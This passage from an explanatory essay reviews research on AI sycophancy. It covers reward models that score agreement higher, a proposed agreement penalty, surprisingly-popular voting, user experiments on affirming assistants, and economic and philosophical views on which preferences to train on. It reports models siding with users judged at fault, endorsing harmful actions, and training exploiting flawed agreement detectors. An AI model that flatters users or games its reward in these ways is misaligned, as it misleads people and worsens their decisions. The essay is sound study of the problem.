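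Training can reduce sycophancy even when agreement wins most of the votes. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers beat the corrections by 60 to 40, but the remaining 10% are so grovelling that they lose by 99 to 1. People choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons, yet B is about −0.09, because a heavy defeat counts for much more than a narrow win. Light training would make this assistant less sycophantic. The average leanings reported for preference datasets therefore can't predict the effect of training unless we also know how lopsided the individual comparisons were.

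People's choices may also fit no single scale of scores, for example if they prefer one answer to a second and the second to a third, but the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is positive and the fitted scores still favour correction. They also prove that if the true and predicted shares all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, the mean gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With shares between 20% and 80% and an average error of two percentage points, that minimum is B − 0.125. A bias of 0.41 would easily survive the subtraction, but a bias of 0.1 might not.

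Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour an answer that agrees with a falsehood because it seems kinder to the user or because they believe the falsehood themselves. The second reason is most likely to matter when raters also wrote the requests, so the researchers conjecture that assistants will become more sycophantic if the same people write the requests and judge the answers. They have not tested this, but the Chatbot Arena results described earlier give it some support, since those voters judged answers to their own messages.

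A reward model can learn to give higher scores to responses that agree with the user, whatever the user's view, so a developer can't remove this bias by collecting equal numbers of requests from people with opposite opinions.

### Tests on existing reward models

To find out how often scores favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user. Some users suggested an answer. For example, one asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". Others asked whether the assistant was sure of an answer it had already given. For each request, the researchers had a model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which had been trained on human choices and ranged from about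 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

On roughly 30–40% of requests, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant's earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so using the largest one did not prevent the bias.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicted behaviour. They had a different model write N answers to each request and kept the one with the highest score, so a larger N meant more optimisation. This method can amplify a bias more than the kiosk calculation does, because it uses only the order of the scores. If the model wrote affirming and balanced answers equally often, and affirming ones always scored even slightly higher, picking the best of four would produce an affirming answer 94% of the time.

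As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on requests where the scores had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. An RLHF-trained version of the same model was also more sycophantic than the version without RLHF.

This is good evidence that the sign of the gap matters, but the figure of 30–40% is less certain. The instructions to support the user probably made those answers more assertive and encouraging as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that simply gave cheerful prose higher scores could have produced some of the gap. For some requests, it is also unclear what a correction would be, as when a user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. Most of the requests were quiz questions, on which people have less at stake than the kiosk owner does.

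On the remaining 60–70% of requests, the reward models scored corrections at least as highly on average, and stronger selection made the assistant more truthful. This is also evidence that human feedback doesn't always lead to flattery. A developer who abandoned human feedback altogether would lose that gain in truthfulness.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the rest of the reward in place. When a user holds a false view, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses it:

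corrected score = r − λ × A

The penalty λ should be (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over corrections. If m₀ is larger than m₁, no penalty is needed. In the kiosk example, λ is 0.41, which cancels the gap, so the assistant again affirms the plan half the time.

Of all the models that endorse the false view no more often than the starting model did, the penalised one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. The penalty affects every correction equally, so a friendly correction keeps whatever advantage it had over a curt one.

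The penalty only stops training from making things worse. An assistant that praised half of all bad business plans before RLHF would still praise half of them afterwards. The developer also needs to know which users are mistaken, or the penalty will apply even when the assistant agrees with users who are right.

Even then, the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement. An answer can endorse a plan by not mentioning the rent, and neutrality can be hard to tell from soft approval. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training will tend to find answers that exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a model picked the best of several answers. Subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy in that setting.

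Another response is to replace some human raters with AI judges or written rules, and Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports this. But AI judges also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), gives the same figure and never exceeds about 4.8, however many judges there are. The dependence was stronger among the highly accurate frontier models tested, including models from different companies.

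### Asking voters to predict the vote

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a different remedy, which changes how votes are counted. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" option, the one that receives more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly vote yes because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg vote no and expect to be outnumbered. The predicted yes vote is therefore higher than the actual yes vote, so the method selects no. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't correct the error, because the two groups are about equally confident.

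The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The art prices show how a shared belief can skew a vote. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts that same knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

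For the kiosk, suppose 60% of raters prefer the affirming answer but on average they predict that 75% will. The balanced answer then wins because it gets 40% of the vote, more than the predicted 25%. If raters had predicted an even split, the affirming answer would have won. The method works only if some raters recognize the flattery and expect others to be swayed by it, and only if the question has a right answer. If the choice is purely a matter of taste, a surprisingly popular tone is just more popular than people thought. Raters could also manipulate the result by giving falsely low predictions for the answer they want. Prelec and colleagues would discourage this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

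The closest trial on assistant behaviour, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), used that scoring rule with no human raters. A small model answered each true-or-false question 64 times while a user pressed an opinion on it, and each time it also predicted how often people would answer "true". Training rewarded answers that were more common than predicted. The share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Of four other small models, one improved on the same test and three barely changed. Training the first model on examples with known correct answers worked at least as well and used about one-eightieth of the computation.

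Pooling the answers of several AI models looks less promising. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved that, in their setting, the surprisingly popular rule does not give the correct answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does. They argue that capable models have less of the systematic bias that the rule relies on in human crowds, though the shared errors Hossain and colleagues measured suggest that some bias remains.

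Neither study asked people who rate an assistant's answers to predict one another's choices, and no published trial appears to have done so. Such a trial would add one question to each vote. If the requests contained checkable mistakes, like the kiosk's rent, researchers could see whether the surprisingly popular answer corrected the user more often than the majority's choice did.

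## What people say they want and what they choose

People's stated preferences are what they say they want when asked, while their revealed preferences are what their choices, ratings and use suggest they want. Votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings record only revealed preferences, so a developer who trains on them can miss something people sincerely want but don't act on. The kiosk owner might ask for an honest assistant and then give the affirming answer a thumbs-up. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to this gap, and their results depend a good deal on which assistants the researchers compared.

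### What people ask for

The broadest evidence on stated wishes comes from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Participants imagined giving an AI model its instructions and described, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show and the behaviour they did not want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, followed by friendliness and care at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. About 18% objected to an assistant that was biased or tried to influence their opinions.

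The answers are weak evidence that half of all users want an assistant to correct them. The researchers had no category for flattery, and most people who asked for truth wrote only "factual", "accurate" or something similar. A person can want accurate dates and still want support in a quarrel. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may leave out whatever they take for granted. If assistants already seem friendly, few people will think to ask for friendliness, even if they would miss it. Two people who coded the same sample also agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

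Respondents were divided on warmth. Of the roughly 15% who mentioned how human an assistant should seem, 57% wanted a human manner, 33% opposed it and the rest had mixed feelings. One person who wanted it knew the feeling would not be real and wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Others asked the assistant to keep its distance, and a few found the human manner creepy. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for friendliness and care, and people with graduate degrees were about 9 points less likely, though this analysis was exploratory.

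People also disagree about sycophancy itself. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, one participant feared that a chatbot would never question a user's "own behavior and patterns". Others valued the affirmation, often because they had no comparable support from people. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users complained about sycophancy, but one expected sycophantic replies "because I prefer significant affirmation". A developer therefore can't assume that everyone who rewards affirmation is acting against their stated wishes.

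In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 228 Americans to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then rate how important various kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI system. Those rating support from someone close put much more weight on understanding and care, by 0.77 standard deviations, and on validation and recognition of their strengths, by 0.64. (Researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.8 large.) The two groups showed no detectable difference for practical advice and new perspectives. When asked in advance, then, people mostly looked to friends and family for comfort but showed no such preference about where information came from.

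### Being backed in a quarrel

What people like in a conversation can differ from what they say they want. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, the excessive affirmation of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. It can occur even when the assistant disagrees with the user's words. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", the reply both contradicts and flatters them.

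Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta affirmed users' actions, using 11,587 requests. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

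Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, which had again ruled against the person in their position. They then read a reply that either backed them or found fault with them. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it over eight turns with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

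After affirmation, people rated themselves, on average, 62% and 43% more right in the imagined dilemmas, and 25% more right in the real conflicts. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28%, 21% and 10% lower, respectively. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dilemma, and 75% of them apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

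Yet participants rated the affirming assistant's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the live conversations about real conflicts, they were also 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it makes people more inclined to return even though it harms them.

Friendliness doesn't explain these effects. In one experiment, the researchers wrote half the replies in a warm, human style and half in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another, they told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants had a higher opinion of it, but affirmation swayed both groups to a similar degree.

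The choice of comparison limits what the experiments can show. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and left out a neutral assistant because people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. The experiments therefore show that participants preferred affirmation to disapproval, which is not surprising. Without a group that received no advice, we also can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Some participants in the live conversations may have been right about their own quarrels, and it would not be a mistake for them to become more confident of that.

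In an additional experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one in conversations with 1,099 people about conflicts. A single conversation with the affirming assistant did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. Blame is a different measure from willingness to apologise, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that criticism produced some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured.

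### Three weeks of affirmation

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main studies with 3,075 participants, using assistants that were all built on GPT-4o and given the same instructions about tone. The affirming assistant supported the user's views, and the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two of the studies also included an assistant that questioned the user's reasoning. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people even when it isn't instructed to, the researchers used a second pass to strip validating language from the neutral assistant's answers, which made it less validating than an ordinary chatbot.

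When 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the assistants, they rated the affirming one 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for understanding and care, and 0.73 higher for validation. They rated its practical advice no higher. So the affirming assistant gave people the comfort they had said they wanted mainly from friends and family. In the next study, with 592 people, those who had talked to the affirming assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had talked about the matter enough.

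The appeal lasted in a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers chose because uncritical support could do harm. People felt more understood by the affirming assistant from the start, and the feeling grew, although the assistant kept no memory between conversations. They also found it more helpful than the others and felt better after talking to it.

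Over the three weeks, people with the affirming assistant became almost as inclined to take a personal question to it as to someone close to them. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral assistant. The affirming group was also a little less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with other people. Feeling understood by the assistant brought none of the benefits that tend to go with feeling understood by a friend, such as greater intellectual humility.

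These effects are small, and the researchers had registered the measure of social satisfaction as exploratory. But the trial did show that people don't tire of affirmation within three weeks, even on topics where it may be bad for them. A developer who waited three weeks to collect ratings would still find that users favoured the affirming assistant.

In the last study, 500 people described a situation of their own and exchanged three messages with each assistant, labelled A, B and C. They then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. The affirming assistant won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it had given the most objective advice.

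This is the most direct evidence that people choose affirmation when they are offered alternatives. But nobody judged whether the participants' plans or feelings deserved support, so the 54.6% includes people who were right and were told so. It measures a preference for affirmation, only some of which was sycophantic.

### How someone can ask for honesty and choose flattery

One explanation is that people mistake agreement for honesty. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently called the sycophantic assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their view. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who sincerely asked PRISM's researchers for an unbiased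 assistant could therefore choose a flattering one because it seemed unbiased.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found something similar when they checked 50 of the PRISM participants' conversations with AI models. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases only illustrate the problem, but users often could not see the errors. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. When this user asked for truth, they may have wanted agreement.

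The other explanation is that people want different things at different moments. The participants who chose the affirming assistant because it understood them weren't claiming that its advice was better, and may have known that it was soft on them. The distinction matters for a developer because a kiosk owner who mistakes flattery for analysis would probably change their mind after seeing that rent is 73% of sales, while one who wanted encouragement after a hard week might not.

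Even revealed preferences can conflict with one another. *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies in which Joshua Wenger and colleagues let people choose between an empathetic response from a human and one from ChatGPT. Before reading any response, people chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but after reading, they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. Users offered a menu of temperaments might likewise choose "candid" and then rate candid answers poorly.

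### Holding to the right answer

If people ask for truthfulness most, an assistant that keeps to correct answers should earn good ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, stand by its answers unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and remain respectful. The ordinary version had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic version could still raise concerns gently, while the strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

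The researchers measured how often each version validated users in social situations and how many of its answers stayed correct after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In a separate study, they randomly assigned 200 people to the four versions. Each person discussed three policy questions with the assistant and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Validated the user | Correct after repeated pressure | Respect rating, relative to objective | Satisfaction rating, relative to objective |
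|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 78% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions answered 53% to 54% of general-knowledge questions correctly when nobody pressed them. The strongly sycophantic version was therefore as accurate as the objective one until someone pressed it, and then it gave way. Yet people found the objective version the least respectful and the least satisfying, and they trusted it less than the ordinary one. They also became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

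Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The policy questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day working week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. None of these has a correct answer the way a quiz question does. No participant marked an assistant down for defending a fact. People may have resented pushback on matters of opinion, some of it perhaps unwarranted, or they may have disliked how the objective version phrased its disagreement. The researchers did not separate tone from agreement, and a friendlier version might keep to its position just as well and lose less approval.

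In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the assistant's feedback. Users of the objective version added about 15 words to each draft on average, while users of the mildly sycophantic version added about 7, but the final emails were of similar quality. The task may have been too easy to reveal any benefit from candour.

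The table also shows no statistically significant difference in respect or satisfaction between the strongly sycophantic version and the ordinarily sycophantic one. The strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points higher on respect and 0.12 points lower on satisfaction. With roughly 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

### Decisions about money, risk and other people

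Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had a much larger sample of about 1,500 American adults. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study. In one, a participant has $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount will double but has a 10% chance of getting lost. Others concern investments, taxes, forecasts and support for public policies. Many of the tasks paid real money.

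Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to an assistant for up to four minutes before deciding. The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. The researchers created a more sycophantic version by adding an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it, which raised the share to 77%.

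After each conversation, participants rated the assistant and said whether they would like the same one for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, so people had some reason to answer honestly. The more sycophantic assistant scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 lower on enjoyment, on five-point scales with averages of about 3.5. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, against an average of 65%, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

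These penalties are too small to show that people dislike flattery. But they come from about 10,000 conversations, so it is very unlikely that people strongly want extra sycophancy in such tasks. The underlying model mattered more. People rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

The assistants' effect on decisions surprised most of the experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann consulted. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choice of people leaning up (towards sending more money to the stranger, say) and that of people leaning down. Among participants who had no conversation, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary assistant lowered the choices of those leaning up by 0.113 and raised the choices of those leaning down by 0.103:

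change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Ordinary AI advice therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even an assistant that favours the user's side mentions things the user had overlooked. That fits the tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. In tasks without a correct answer, closer agreement between people isn't necessarily an improvement, because they had all consulted much the same adviser.

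Most of this effect disappeared with the more sycophantic assistant, where the gap shrank by only 0.033, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This assistant also tended to reduce errors less, while making people more certain of their choices. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary advice can help despite its sycophancy, but it gives no reason to think the sycophancy is harmless.

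### Whether people want about the amount they have

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. If so, experiments that seem to disagree about the appeal of flattery may have measured the same preference at different levels of validation.

| Study | Subject | Assistants compared | Length of contact | Preferred |
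|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Imagined or real quarrels | Affirming, disapproving | One reply or eight turns | Affirming |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, final study | People's own situations | Affirming, neutral, challenging | Three turns each | Affirming (54.6%) |
| Naveed and Fain, first study | Three policy questions | Objective, ordinary, two sycophantic | Up to seven turns per question | All others over objective |
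| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic decisions | Ordinary, more sycophantic | Up to four minutes per decision | Ordinary, slightly |

In the live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming assistant endorsed users about as often as commercial products do, so participants were in effect choosing an ordinary assistant over a much harsher one. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one assistant that affirmed people and two that affirmed them less than a normal product would, but no ordinary one. Together, the results suggest that approval rises as an assistant moves from critical to ordinary, then levels off or dips slightly as it becomes more affirming. If so, the four studies are compatible.

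Two research teams found fairly good evidence that people want no more affirmation than they already get when making decisions or discussing policy. Nobody has compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one for quarrels and personal troubles, where affirmation seems to appeal most, and people may well prefer more of it there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that votes in training data also vary with the setting, so it would be surprising if people preferred the same level of affirmation for all uses.

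The GPT-4o update of April 2025 doesn't fit the idea well, because trial users seemed to like it despite its added sycophancy. They may have liked its other changes. But the researchers in these experiments made their assistants more sycophantic with a few sentences of instruction, which may have produced clumsy flattery. Training on approval could produce subtler flattery that people like more.

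It is harder to show that people don't want less affirmation than ordinary assistants give. Only Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary assistant with a less sycophantic one, and people may have rated the second lower because of its manner. A better test would have people discuss the same personal problem with equally friendly assistants at several levels of agreement, including the ordinary level.

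Even if the present level of sycophancy is the most popular, that would be weak evidence in its favour, because developers already use approval to train and select their models. Conlon and Schwardmann note that their results are consistent with companies having calibrated sycophancy to users' tastes. At that level, the models sided with about half of the Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

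An average can also hide disagreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered 500 participants their three assistants, 227 did not choose the affirming one. If some people want a supporter and others want a critic, a moderate temperament could earn the best average rating while being few people's first choice.

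## Which preferences should count

Suppose the kiosk owner asks for frank criticism, receives the balanced answer and gives it a thumbs-down. A month later, the owner has turned down the lease and is glad of the advice. The request and the later gladness are evidence for candour, but the rating is evidence against it. A developer with a record of all three must decide which to train on.

The later verdict is the closest of the three to a reflective preference, which is what a person would endorse after learning the effects and thinking them over. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this should outweigh what people choose at the time, and some doubt that anyone can identify it.

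### Letting choices decide

Economists usually treat what a person chooses as better for that person than the available alternatives. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe two possible grounds for this in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Choices may reveal a person's true objectives, or they may deserve respect simply because they are that person's choices. They take the second view, which doesn't require outsiders to guess what a person's true objectives are.

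The kiosk owner asked for candour but gave the candid answer a thumbs-down. Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If we treat the thumbs-down as a sign that the owner would have picked the affirming answer, neither answer ranks above the other, and the developer has to accept that the owner's preference is ambiguous.

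One could trust the request, because the owner made it calmly before any criticism arrived, or equally the rating, because people may not know how criticism feels until they get it. Letting the owner decide in advance which one should count wouldn't help. As Bernheim and Rangel point out for similar cases, the owner would make that decision in the same calm state as the request, so it can't settle whether that state is the right one to judge from.

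They would, however, disregard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, when the traffic comes from the right. Nobody concludes that these visitors wanted an accident. A developer could apply the same idea by asking the owner who gives a thumbs-down roughly what share of sales would go on rent. The rating deserves little weight if the owner says 20%, because they haven't taken in the answer, but an owner who says 73% has understood it, and the developer would have no such reason to discard the rating.

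On this approach, the owner's later gladness matters mainly as evidence about the rating, for example if the owner now says, "I hadn't noticed what the rent would do." The gladness isn't a choice, because the owner can no longer decide which answer to receive.

A developer will usually have far more quick ratings than considered judgments, but that is not a good reason to favor the quick ratings. Bernheim and Rangel warn against ranking choices by how common they are, because the conditions in which people decide well may be rare. If someone understands a set of figures only when they appear in a particular form, the choice they make after seeing that form is a better guide to what they want than their usual choice.

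### What a better-informed user would want

The economist John Harsanyi was more willing to disregard people's choices. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he defines an informed preference as one that a person would hold if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He considers an actual preference mistaken if it conflicts with the informed one. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A, which he would want if he knew the medical facts.

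The owner's thumbs-down was mistaken in this sense if the owner would have given a thumbs-up after fully understanding the figures. The owner's gladness a month later is good evidence of that, but not proof, because by then the owner has also learned things that nobody could have known at the time. If another kiosk had opened on the same pitch and prospered, the owner might now resent advice that was just as sound. Harsanyi accepts that nobody can observe an informed preference directly.

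Better information does not always favour candour, because two people who know all the facts can want opposite things. Harsanyi considers dying patients in severe pain who risk addiction to their painkillers. Most of them would presumably choose relief after careful thought, and he would accept that as their true interest. He also mentions that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, even in torment.

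Harsanyi also excludes "spurious" preferences, including those that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. This would sometimes be a reason to discount a person's request but not their rating, since they may ask for brutal honesty mainly because they like to think they can take it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work suggests a different reason to side with the request. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire should be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. A "wanton", as *Frankfurt's Theory* defines it, has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which desires lead to action.

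The kiosk owner may want reassurance but also want not to act on that desire. If so, the thumbs-down reflects a desire the owner doesn't endorse, like an addict's desire for the next dose, and the request reflects one the owner does. But another user may be content to want reassurance, as one ChatGPT user quoted earlier was. Both would leave the same thumbs-down, so a developer would have to ask them which desire they endorse.

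### Filtering preferences before counting them

Some people want to be cruel, and Goodin (2010) begins *Laundering preferences* with the problem this poses for any theory that aims to give people what they want. A society can use what Goodin calls an output filter, counting every preference and then blocking certain results, as constitutional rights do. He also argues for input filters, which exclude some preferences from the count, and he tries to justify the exclusions by appeal to people's own preferences.

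Three of Goodin's grounds could apply to the kiosk owner. First, a choice made in ignorance may misrepresent what the person prefers. Second, people may say which of their preferences they want to be guided by, as the owner did by asking for frankness. Third, such a preference may be implicit in their other aims. Goodin borrows the example of a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt, though all the driver's plans depend on staying healthy. Similarly, someone who has saved for years to run a business presumably wants it to survive, and so has a reason to want the sums checked.

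A developer could build an input filter by removing votes for undeserved praise from the preference data before training the reward model. An output filter would leave the votes in and forbid the assistant to give such praise. The input filter depends on the developer's judgement about which votes to remove, and that judgement becomes less reliable as the supposed preference becomes more implicit. For example, a developer can more safely assume that people want to protect their health, which nearly everyone needs, than that they want to avoid a bad bet on a dream, which some would take knowingly.

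Goodin also sees a problem with favouring second-order desires. If preferences differ only in strength, a weak wish to welcome criticism shouldn't outweigh a strong dislike of receiving it. To give the weaker wish priority, one has to argue that it matters in some other way, for example because the person's self-respect depends on it.

The case for filtering is stronger when someone has a preference to harm someone else. Goodin takes up Harsanyi's argument that we count people's preferences because we sympathise with them, and that sympathy can't oblige us to help one person hurt another. This would justify excluding the vote of the tenant mentioned earlier, who wanted help with a campaign of fake reviews against a landlord, even if the tenant was fully informed and wholeheartedly endorsed the preference.

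### Whether there is a true preference to find

Some economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychological shell, without explaining how that agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. They see a similar assumption in Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to delete suspect choices.

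An inconsistency doesn't show which of two choices is wrong. In one experiment, students who had already received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students offered a choice between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but that doesn't make $7.12 too high or $3.12 too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is displayed prominently. The researchers see no reason to think SuperReasoner would be different. Wanting a cake more when it catches your eye doesn't have to involve a reasoning error, so perfect reasoning wouldn't necessarily remove that effect.

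This is a serious objection to claims about how much comfort the kiosk owner "really" wants, but a weaker one to correcting the owner's sums. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has probably made a mistake if confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it needs to for identical electricity. The prices rank the tariffs independently of the household's perceptions. Similarly, the rent takes 73% of sales whatever the owner feels about it. A developer can therefore discount a rating based on misread figures without claiming to know how gently the owner should hear about them.

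*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification against the charge by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This defence requires no inner agent, only the claim that the owner's request and rating don't fit together. The owner could make them fit by giving up either one, though, so consistency alone doesn't favour candour.

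Collins's *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* describes Sugden's own alternative as contractarian. Contractarians judge an arrangement by whether the people concerned could agree to it, rather than by a planner's estimate of their welfare. For assistants, this would favour letting people easily choose a temperament and not interfering with their choices, even inconsistent ones. It wouldn't settle which temperament a developer should give people who never choose.

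### When more use leaves people worse off

Ignoring ratings and counting how much people use the assistant can fail to avoid these disputes, even if the company cares only about its users' happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why by comparing the company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because the guests keep emptying it, when some of them may be hoping the host will take it away.

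Their model describes a feed of posts or videos, but each item could also be an exchange with an assistant. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self continues to the next without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

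A visit therefore has two parts. For the first 1/(1 − q) items on average, the reflective self gains v − W per item. After that, the user stays only because the impulsive self keeps going, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost W each. Adding the two parts gives

average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

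If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't visit at all. The table shows some results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Version of the assistant | q | p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
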